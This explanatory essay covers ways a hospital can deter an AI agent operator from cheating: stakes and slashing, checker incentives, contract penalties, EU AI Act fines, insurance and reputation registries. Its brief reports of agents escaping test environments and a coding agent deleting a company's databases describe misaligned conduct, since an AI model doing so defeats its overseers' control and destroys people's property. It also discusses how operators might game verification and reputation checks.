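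A government review recommended compulsory reporting within set time limits, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations and plans to introduce a bill in 2027, but the hospital can write its own time limits into the contract now. The operator should search its logs for incidents at least once a week and report any incident within 24 hours of finding it. It should telephone a named person at the hospital and keep trying until somebody confirms receiving the report.

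## Stakes, fines and insurance

Even with daily checks and tamper-evident logs, the hospital will miss some breaches. It can still discourage deliberate ones by making sure the operator would expect to lose money on them.

Suppose the operator could save $2,000 a month by having a cheaper model write the replies, which is 0.2 cents on each of a million. Call this saving $G$. The operator keeps it either way, but each month there is a chance $p$ that the hospital catches the substitution, and the operator then loses an amount $L$. A month of cheating is worth $G - pL$ on average, so honesty pays better when

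$$pL > G$$

The loss has to exceed $20,000 if the hospital has a 10% chance of catching the operator each month, and $200,000 if the chance is 1%. Planning to cheat until caught doesn't help the operator. At 10% a month, it would cheat for ten months on average before being caught, saving $20,000, and then lose the same amount.

$L$ includes all the losses the operator would suffer if a breach were discovered, such as damages, fines and lost customers. The most dependable part is a stake, which is money the operator deposits in advance and forfeits if someone proves a breach.

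Better checks reduce the stake the hospital needs. If the model's weights are public and the hospital recomputes 29 random replies a month, it is practically certain to catch an operator that always uses a substitute model, so a stake just above $2,000 is enough. Using the substitute for a tenth of the replies would save only $200, and the hospital would still catch it 95% of the time. Secret breaches are much harder to deter. If the operator sold patient data for $2,000 a month and the hospital had a 1% chance of finding out, the stake would have to be a hundred times the monthly gain.

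All this assumes that the operator estimates its chances correctly. One that thinks nobody is checking will cheat whatever the stake.

### What a stake costs an honest operator

An honest operator can lose its stake to a false alarm. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% a month and a stake of $200,000, it loses $200 a month on average, but it has about a 1.2% chance each year of losing the full $200,000, which could bankrupt a small firm. Tying up the money costs about another $830 a month at 5% interest. The operator will presumably pass both costs on to the hospital.

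False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an honest operator can still be penalized. If $f$ is the false-positive rate, honesty is more profitable than cheating only when $(p-f)L > G$. With $p$ at 1% and $f$ at 0.1%, the loss has to exceed about $222,000 instead of $200,000. If the two rates were equal, no stake would be large enough. The hospital's monthly identity test may wrongly flag an honest operator 1% of the time, so forfeiting $200,000 on a single alarm would cost that operator $2,000 a month on average, as much as it would save by cheating. Requiring a second, independent test to fail too would cut that cost to $20.

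Honest operators sometimes lose stakes. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, requires a deposit for each computer that confirms its transactions. *DeFi Infrastructure* reports that 39 of these deposits lost about $1,300 each on one day in September 2025 because of mistakes by two companies. One made its mistake during routine maintenance, and the other accidentally created duplicates while moving its systems.

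### Taking only part of the stake

A network can protect honest providers by taking only part of the stake for each breach, but the penalty then shrinks with each forfeiture, and cheating can become profitable. Suppose an operator saves $2,000 a month by cheating, the chance of detection is 10% a month, and each proven breach costs the operator a fifth of its remaining stake. With a stake of $100,000, the expected loss is 10% of $20,000, or $2,000 a month, which equals the saving. After the first forfeiture, only $80,000 is left and the expected loss falls to $1,600 a month, so from then on the operator gains at least $400 a month on average by cheating.

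Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, work out how much larger the stake $S$ has to be. If each breach costs a share $\alpha$ of the remaining stake, steady cheating is unprofitable only when

$$p\alpha S \ge G\left(1 + \frac{\delta p\alpha}{1-\delta}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is roughly the chance that the provider stays for another round. If the provider has a 95% chance of staying another month, it needs to deposit $138,000 instead of $100,000. At 99%, it needs $298,000, because it has more time to profit after its stake has shrunk.

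Shang and colleagues calculate that cheating would earn 1.5% to 8% more than honesty on three existing systems for checking AI answers, including VeriLLM. They estimated this from prices and published settings, not from observed cheating. Taking a provider's whole stake at once would remove the profit, but an honest provider could then lose its stake to one false alarm. They propose checking suspicious providers more often, taking more from those with bad records, and keeping stakes at risk for a while after a provider asks to withdraw. In a deliberately difficult simulation, this cut the profits of the strongest cheating strategies by 31% to 54%. It works less well against a substitute model that doesn't arouse suspicion.

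The hospital can use a simpler remedy because it has a contract with one operator. It can require the operator to refill the stake after each forfeiture or lose the contract.

### Automatic forfeiture on Gonka

In a decentralised AI network, machines with many owners answer customers' requests. A customer may not know who owns the machine that replied, let alone how to sue that owner. Some networks therefore hold cryptocurrency deposits from these owners as stakes, and the network's software takes the money when it finds a breach, a penalty called slashing.

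Gonka is a working network of this kind. A host's influence on the network, its weight, comes from the computing work it contributes. According to Gonka's *Collateral*, the rules for stakes are as follows:

- A host gets 20% of its weight without a stake. To activate the other 80%, it has to deposit the network's coins.
- It forfeits a set percentage of the deposit for submitting an invalid answer, but at most once per epoch, which is about a day.
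- It also forfeits a set percentage if it fails a check of its computing capacity or the network suspends it.
- If it asks for its deposit back, it waits one epoch by default, and the money stays at risk until then.

The second rule protects a host whose faulty software produces a thousand invalid answers in an afternoon. But once a host has given one invalid answer, further cheating that day does not increase this penalty. The short waiting period also helps cheats, because a host could withdraw its deposit before anyone proves a breach that takes a week to investigate. Gonka describes the deposits as still relatively small.

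The network publicly records each forfeiture, and anyone can look it up by the host's address. Gonka's guide gives no total, and customers have to look up the current percentages in the network's settings. A small number of forfeitures could mean either that hosts are honest or that the checks miss most of the cheating.

Acurast, a decentralised computing network that isn't only for AI, makes its record easier to read by showing recent forfeitures in a live feed through Acurast Pulse. The network typically destroys about three quarters of the forfeited money and pays the rest to whoever reported the failure. None of this compensates customers, so a hospital using such a network would need a separate way to compensate injured patients.

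Forfeiture isn't always automatic. *network security*, a guide to Inference.net's test network, explains that the network's governance controls the keys of those who can halt an operator and take its stake. They must wait at least a day after the halt before taking the stake. This gives an honest operator time to present evidence, but the operator depends on Inference.net to judge it fairly.

### Paying people to check

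Software can seize a stake only for a breach it can verify. If a model's weights are public, software can check whether the wrong model wrote a reply by recomputing it, with a tolerance for rounding. Clinicians have to judge whether a reply about chest pain was dangerous, so a stake against harmful replies needs a human referee whom both sides accept.

Somebody also has to do the checking. Suppose a check costs $1, a checker earns $50 for exposing a false answer, and an undetected false answer would cost the checker another $50. *opML* (2024), which describes a system for disputing AI computations, gives the resulting threshold. If $c$ is the cost of a check, $R$ the reward and $H$ the loss from an undetected false answer, checking pays only when the share of false answers exceeds

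$$\frac{c}{R+H} = \frac{1}{50+50} = 1\%$$

If the provider cheats on fewer than 1 answer in 100, a rational checker doesn't check. The provider can then cheat without being caught, so it cheats more until checking becomes worthwhile again. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that rewards for catching cheats can't produce a stable outcome in which the provider never cheats and the checker always checks. No fixed reward is large enough, because the checker's chance of earning it falls as cheating becomes rarer.

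An early proposal, *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016), paid outsiders to challenge suspicious results and settled disputes step by step, as in bisection. Outsiders still had a reason to check only if they expected to find errors. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) found that this problem gets worse when invalid transactions are rarer, and suggested making sure that some are invalid. The hospital could do the same by planting one known false answer in every 20 that it sends to a checker. If a checker earns $25 for each one it finds, a check that costs $1 earns $1.25 on average, even when the operator is honest. The hospital also learns which checkers aren't doing their job.

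VeriLLM uses other defences against lazy checkers. Wang and colleagues designed it so that a computer can't tell whether it is answering a customer or checking someone else's answer. Each checker also cryptographically commits to its result before seeing the others', so it can't copy them.

Penalties for wrong verdicts can drive away good checkers, especially when the question is difficult. *TRUST* (2025), a proposal for auditing AI reasoning with some human checkers, includes a formula for their expected pay. Suppose a clinician earns $2 for each correct verdict and has a 50% chance of losing $20 for each incorrect one. If 5% of their verdicts are wrong, they earn an average of $1.40 per verdict. If harder cases raise that to 20%, they lose an average of 40 cents per verdict, and a sensible clinician will refuse the work.

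### Collusion and bribes

Networks often judge a checker by whether it agrees with the others, which works only if most checkers are honest. In *PolyLink* (2025), checkers score the quality of answers, and one whose score is too far from the median loses part of its stake. If two honest checkers give an answer 3 out of 10 and three dishonest ones give it 9, the median is 9, so the honest checkers lose part of their stake. *PolyLink* assumes that fewer than a third of checkers are dishonest. Smaller groups can still do damage in some designs. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) warns that a fraction of the evaluators can bias a network's scores even when every host is honest.

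Bribery is a danger whenever the stake is larger than the reward for reporting. Suppose a provider would forfeit $200,000, and a quarter of that, $50,000, would go to the checker who reports it. The provider could offer the checker $60,000 to stay silent, and both would be better off. If the whole $200,000 went to the checker, the provider couldn't save money by outbidding the reward, but it might report itself through a second account and get its money back. Using two checkers who don't know about each other makes bribery riskier, since the provider would have to find and pay both.

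### Damages under the hospital's contract

The hospital knows its operator's name and can write the penalty into their contract. To enforce it, the hospital has to prove a breach to a court or arbitrator and then collect the money. If it has a 10% chance of detecting a breach and a 50% chance of collecting afterwards, the penalty has to exceed $40,000 to outweigh a saving of $2,000, compared with $20,000 if collection were certain.

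Contract law may also limit the amount. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the customer's loss, and refuse if it is only a punishment. When a breach is unlikely to be detected, the payment must be many times the operator's gain to deter it, and that can look like punishment. A court might well reduce a $200,000 payment for a substitution that saved the operator $2,000 and hurt nobody. Many suppliers cap their liability at about a year's fees. The hospital should negotiate a higher cap for deliberate breaches and have a neutral third party hold the stake, so that it doesn't have to pursue the operator for payment.

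### European fines

Regulators can fine a company whose customers are too small to punish it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), companies also risk fines of this size if they break the new transparency rules, for example by running a chatbot that doesn't identify itself as automated. A small operator serving European patients could therefore face a fine even if it didn't develop the model.

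Suppose a developer with €10 billion in turnover could save €50 million by skipping safety tests that the law requires. The largest possible fine is 3% of turnover, or €300 million, so the fine alone deters the developer only if it expects at least a one in six chance of paying the full amount. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict access to the European market, which could cost a company with many European customers far more than the fine.

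The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring, and another sent to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data. Companies can be fined for misleading replies. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about agents that had escaped from test environments.

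Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It had not yet imposed any penalty over the incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The outcome of a case could also depend on how far the Act's research exemptions cover incidents during internal tests.

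Detection is a weak point. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents but that her staff lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the Commission's AI Office's reporting channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. These could help, because an employee or a business customer may notice a breach long before a regulator does.

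Companies will also judge their risk by how the Commission handles its first cases. Before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission's leaders that the regime's credibility depended on their using penalties where appropriate. One organisation behind the letter expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

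### What insurers cover

Liability insurance pays people whom a product harms, up to a limit, but it can weaken deterrence because an insured operator bears less of the loss. An insurer can offset this by leaving part of each loss with the operator, charging riskier operators more, or refusing to cover them.

Many older business policies cover harm from AI because nobody thought to exclude it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The broker Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of the AI risks insurers now carry, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Silent cover is starting to disappear. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard wording for many American insurers published three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, the broadest, form CG 40 47, removes bodily injury, property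 damage and advertising claims from general liability policies. Another, CG 40 48, removes only advertising and similar personal claims, so the policy would still cover a patient's injury claim. The third applies to liability for products and completed work.

The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's actual or alleged use of AI. Aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but told them it had no immediate plans to do so. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) argues that many traditional policies still cover AI losses. The law firm represents policyholders, so it has some reason to read those policies generously, but the new exclusions do apply only where an insurer adds them.

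Insurance against cyberattacks has moved in the opposite direction. Leading insurers now expressly include incidents involving AI, though the amounts can be small. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim. These policies also tend to be written for attacks by an intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, using access it already had. A cyber policy might not cover such a loss because nobody broke in.

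The hospital has a similar problem with malpractice insurance. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* considers an AI note-taker that invents a detail, leading to a fatal misdiagnosis. If a doctor read the note and missed the error, the malpractice policy should pay. Coverage is less clear if no human was involved, as with the hospital's agent, which sends replies without a doctor reading them. The hospital should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers such replies, and require the operator to show that the operator's own policy has no AI exclusion.

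Insurers most fear many claims at once. An Aon executive said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims caused by a single fault in a widely used model. Some policies exclude such events, so hospitals that use the same model could all be uninsured if it fails.

### The insurer as an auditor

An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has good reason to examine the agent first. Before setting a price, some insurers simulate how often a system will make errors, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit. Miles Brundage, founder of the audit institute AVERI, expects insurers to start requiring independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance startup that would probably benefit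 from such a requirement.

The hospital could use an insurer's test results as evidence if the operator agrees to share them. But an insurer cares about breaches that lead to claims, so it would have little reason to check whether the operator had secretly substituted a different model that gave equally good advice. An insurer can also cover a known danger at a higher price, so a policy doesn't show that the agent met any particular limit on harmful replies.

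Insurance can discourage people from reporting problems. David Sacks, a member of a White House AI task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes deny executives cover for personal liability if someone had reported a safety issue inside the company. That would give executives a reason to fix reported issues, but also to prefer that nobody report them.

### When the harm exceeds the operator's assets

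A company can't lose more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in 1986 as "the judgment-proof problem". Suppose the operator has $500,000 in assets, and a safeguard costing $20,000 a year would reduce the yearly chance of a $10 million accident from 2% to 1%. The safeguard prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year, so it is well worth buying. But the operator can lose at most $500,000, so the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only $5,000 a year. A purely self-interested operator won't buy it, and raising the penalty from $10 million to $100 million wouldn't change that.

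The same operator has little reason to buy full insurance, because a fair premium for the $10 million risk would be $200,000 a year, while its expected loss without insurance is only $10,000. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, as many do for drivers and some dangerous industries. The hospital can require both in its contract, although some good small operators may then be unable to bid.

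Large AI developers have much more to lose, but they could also cause much more harm. Munich Re offers cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, and one specialist insurer told the Wall Street Journal that no one offers the billions in cover that the largest companies want. Hindustan Times, which carries the report, adds that a major incident could overwhelm even these companies' finances. Penalties are therefore the weakest deterrent against the largest possible harms, for which regulators have to rely more on inspections and limits imposed before anything goes wrong.

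For ordinary cheating, the fewer assets the operator has, the better the hospital's checks have to be. If the operator has assets $A$, a penalty can deter it only if the chance of detection $p$ exceeds $G/A$, where $G$ is the gain from cheating. An operator with $80,000 that could save $2,000 a month won't be deterred by a 1% monthly chance of detection, however large the fine in its contract. The hospital has to raise that chance above 2.5%, and it should check the operator's accounts before relying on any penalty.

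### What the hospital can infer from a stake

Suppose the operator has deposited $30,000 and the hospital has a 10% chance each month of catching a substitution. Substituting a model would then carry an expected loss of $3,000 a month, so the hospital can infer that doing it to save $2,000 a month would be irrational. That inference fails if the real saving is $5,000, or if a data broker offers the operator $100,000 for the patients' records. The deposit also deters only breaches that the operator chooses to commit. The threat of losing it won't prevent the agent from misreading Spanish messages about chest pain if the operator doesn't know about the problem.

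## Reputation scores

The hospital can also ask the operator's other customers how it has treated them. A clinic that has used the agent for two years knows things the hospital couldn't learn from a month of tests, and asking takes only a phone call. But customers can report only what they noticed. The clinic can tell whether replies arrived on time and whether the bill matched the contract. It probably can't tell which model wrote the replies or who else read them. Its agent may also have had a different system prompt from the hospital's.

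### From reports to a score

A simple percentage ranks a provider with one good report out of one above a provider with 98 out of 100. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, avoid this by adding one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one. With $r$ good reports and $s$ bad ones, the score is

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The first provider now scores 2/3, or 0.67, and the second scores 99/102, or 0.97. A provider with no reports scores 0.5. The score is the expected share of good outcomes for someone who initially considered every share from 0 to 1 equally likely.

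A service may have changed since old reports were made, so Jøsang and Ismail also give them less weight. Suppose each new report multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.9. A long run of good reports then has a total weight of about 10, for a score of 11/12, or 0.92. One bad report lowers the score to 10/12, or 0.83. If all reports had equal weight, one bad report after 1,000 good ones would leave the score at 0.998.

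The beta score can also give more weight to reports from reporters with good reputations. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed for file-sharing networks, does this for a whole network at once. Each member $i$ divides its trust among the others according to its own good and bad experiences with them, giving member $j$ a share $c_{ij}$. The system then repeatedly updates everyone's standing $t_j$:

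$$t_j \leftarrow (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j$$

The sum weights each member's opinion by that member's own standing. The last term gives a fixed share $a$ of all standing to a few members whom the designers trusted from the start, and $p_j$ is member $j$'s part of that share.

Suppose A and B have dealt honestly with each other, while X and Y only praise each other. If $a$ is 0.2 and the designers trusted A, the standing of X and Y shrinks by a fifth in each round and approaches zero. A ends up with 0.56 and B with 0.44. But if X tricks B into giving it half of B's trust, X and Y together end up with 47% of all standing.

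In simulations where 40% of the members colluded to spread fake files, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Most of the remaining fakes came from honest members' mistakes. Colluders did better when some of them supplied only genuine files and used the reputation they earned to promote the others. EigenTrust relies on a group of members trusted from the start, and Kamvar and colleagues warn that this group must not include any colluders. The scores are also relative, so the highest-ranked provider may still be mediocre.

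### The value of a good name

A reputation can deter cheating as well as predict it, because an exposed operator loses future business. Suppose the operator earns a profit of $10,000 a month from fifty similar customers. It values each month's profit at 0.98 of the previous month's, because of interest and the chance that it will go out of business. Its future profit, starting next month, is worth

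$$V = \$10{,}000 \times (0.98 + 0.98^2 + \dots) = \$10{,}000 \times \frac{0.98}{1-0.98} = \$490{,}000$$

If exposure would drive away every customer, the operator's future profit $V$, here $490,000, works like a stake. Cheating once is then unprofitable if the gain is below $pV$, where $p$ is the chance of exposure. Certain exposure deters cheating for gains up to $490,000, but a 1% chance deters it only for gains up to $4,900. Shared reports matter because if only the hospital knew of a breach, the operator would lose one customer in fifty, or $9,800 of future profit.

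Customers don't always react so strongly. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites two studies of the auction site eBay suggesting that negative comments lowered sellers' prices for at least some products. Neither study found a clear effect from positive comments.

### Invented reviewers, new names and final frauds

An operator with five good reports and five bad ones has a beta score of 0.5. If it writes 100 good reports under invented names, its score rises to 0.95. Creating many identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. EigenTrust limits what invented members can gain by praising one another, but it sends some requests to newcomers so they can build a reputation. An attacker with thousands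 of new identities could receive most of those requests.

A provider can also escape a bad record by changing its name. Customers could respond by distrusting all newcomers until they prove themselves, which Friedman and Resnick call making them "pay their dues". Suppose a new operator earns nothing for six months before customers trust it enough to pay full price. A provider that is caught cheating and starts again under a new name then loses six months' profit, about $56,000, instead of $490,000. If the chance of being caught is 1%, that loss deters cheating only for gains of up to $560.

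Distrust also hurts honest newcomers. Everyone could instead trust newcomers and stop cooperating if anyone ever cheated, but then a single mistake would end all cooperation in the market. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large market with occasional mistakes and free name changes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than making newcomers accept worse treatment until they earn trust. An entry fee or a stake puts a price on a new identity, but it keeps out honest providers that can't afford it. They also suggest a certificate that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per market, which requires an issuer that everyone trusts. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) similarly identifies conditions in which reputation alone isn't enough in markets for AI agents, and shows how financial penalties can change an agent's incentives.

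A provider that plans to leave the market has little future profit to protect, so it may use its good reputation to commit one last fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. A score that quickly discounts old reports wouldn't have helped, because the earlier sales were honest. The hospital should be more careful with an operator that is losing customers or looking for a buyer, even if its score is excellent.

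### Harm that users don't notice

Even honest reports from real customers may provide very little evidence about safety. Economists call services *credence goods* when buyers have trouble judging their quality. *Contesting fake news* (2025) describes a category called *label credence goods*, whose flaws buyers don't detect even after using them. Medical advice from an agent is often like this. If the agent wrongly tells a patient with chest pain to rest, the patient may recover anyway and leave a good review. If the patient gets worse, the family may blame the illness.

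Suppose one harmful reply in ten causes a visible injury, one in five injured patients connects the injury with the reply, and half of those patients complain publicly. Then only 1% of harmful replies lead to a complaint. An agent at the hospital's limit sends 100 harmful replies a month and receives one complaint, while an agent ten times as dangerous receives ten. If all the other replies among the month's million count as good, both agents have a beta score that rounds to 100.00%.

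Rare harms would be hard to detect from reviews even if every user recognised them. An agent that harms one user in 100,000 has a 99% chance of getting 999 good reports and no bad ones, and an agent that harms one in 10,000 still has a 90% chance. Such a record favours the safer agent by only 1.1 to 1, so it should barely change the hospital's opinion. By the $3/n$ rule, 999 clean reports show only that the agent harms fewer than about 3 users in 1,000.

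A malicious provider can exploit a reputation score by behaving well most of the time. Kamvar and colleagues consider a member of a file-sharing network that sends one infected file in every 100 and genuine files otherwise, and they acknowledge that their reputation system, EigenTrust, doesn't address this threat. EigenTrust subtracts bad experiences from good ones, so the attacker gains 98 points for every 100 files.

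Reputation also does little to discourage carelessness when harm is hard to trace. If the operator could save $20,000 by not testing a new system prompt, and had a 1% chance of being blamed for the results, it would expect to lose only $4,900 in future profit. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that language models increasingly come from many small providers with less reputation to lose, but that large, heavily regulated industries have also exploited what buyers couldn't see, as when car makers falsified emissions data.

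Customers can learn more about safety by sharing test results than by sharing ratings. If one hospital would need to grade 30,000 random replies alone, ten hospitals using the same configuration could grade 3,000 each and combine the results. The combined result is an average, though, and one hospital's patients may still fare worse.

### Registries for AI agents

An AI agent that hires other agents can't telephone their previous customers. In De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, the proposed solution is a set of three public registries on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers:

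- The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a description of its services.
- The reputation registry holds other users' ratings.
- The validation registry records independent checks, such as a recomputed answer or an attestation.

Under the proposal, the strength of the evidence should match the value at risk, so a medical diagnosis should require stronger evidence than a pizza order. A hospital's agent would therefore need more than ratings.

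The August 2025 draft let customers rate a provider only if the provider had authorised them. This would have prevented strangers from leaving ratings, but it might also have let providers block critics. The version that went live on Ethereum in January 2026 lets anyone rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators, and an owner can get around that rule by opening another account.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the registries on Ethereum and two other blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

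| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings that cite no payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without ratings once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
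| Typical cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base might have paid for services without recording the payments, and found that only 6.2% had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there typically use. They flagged reviewers as coordinated if the first money in their accounts came from the same source. This is circumstantial evidence, since a company could also fund accounts for genuine customers. But many of the flagged groups also reviewed one agent after another using the same scores and labels.

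The ratings are also easy to distort because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Some users entered an agent's revenue in dollars in the field that others used for a score out of 100. Even with ratings capped at 100, one extra top rating would raise the typical agent's average above 90. Submitting it on Base would cost about a quarter of a cent, while the typical agent had received $0.70 in payments. The study didn't establish whether manipulated scores had caused anyone to lose money.

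The validation registry, which would hold the strongest evidence, wasn't yet running on any of the three blockchains. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median instead of the average, tying each rating to a payment or task, and limiting the influence of accounts funded from the same source.

Payments can also replace ratings. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million. It rates a provider by the chains of payments that connect it to businesses the buyer already trusts. For example, the hospital and a clinic might both pay the same transcription company, and the clinic might also pay the operator. Invented customers who pay only one another add nothing to this connection. In simulated attacks involving 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers spent. *AgentValve* (2026), a system for authorising agents'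 payments, similarly prevents invented identities from increasing the trust that honest agents extend to their group. But a payment shows only that somebody bought the service, and patients' families could keep paying for an agent that gives dangerous advice.

### When a score helps

The hospital can give a score more weight under these conditions:

- **A new identity is costly.** *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends linking each agent to a responsible person, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. The hospital can look up the operator's directors and check whether they ran an earlier company that failed.
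- **The reports come from real customers.** Operators tend to recommend their happiest customers, so the hospital should ask for the full list, pick five at random and confirm that they paid for the service.
- **Customers can see failures.** They can judge outages, billing errors and late replies much better than they can judge medical advice.
- **The operator expects to stay in business.** Long contracts with many customers give it more future profit to lose.

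If these conditions hold, a good record is most useful for checking claims about the operator's conduct, which no test before signing can establish. The hospital should ask each of the five customers whether the operator ever changed the agent without notice, and whether the customer learned of the last serious fault from the operator or from patients.
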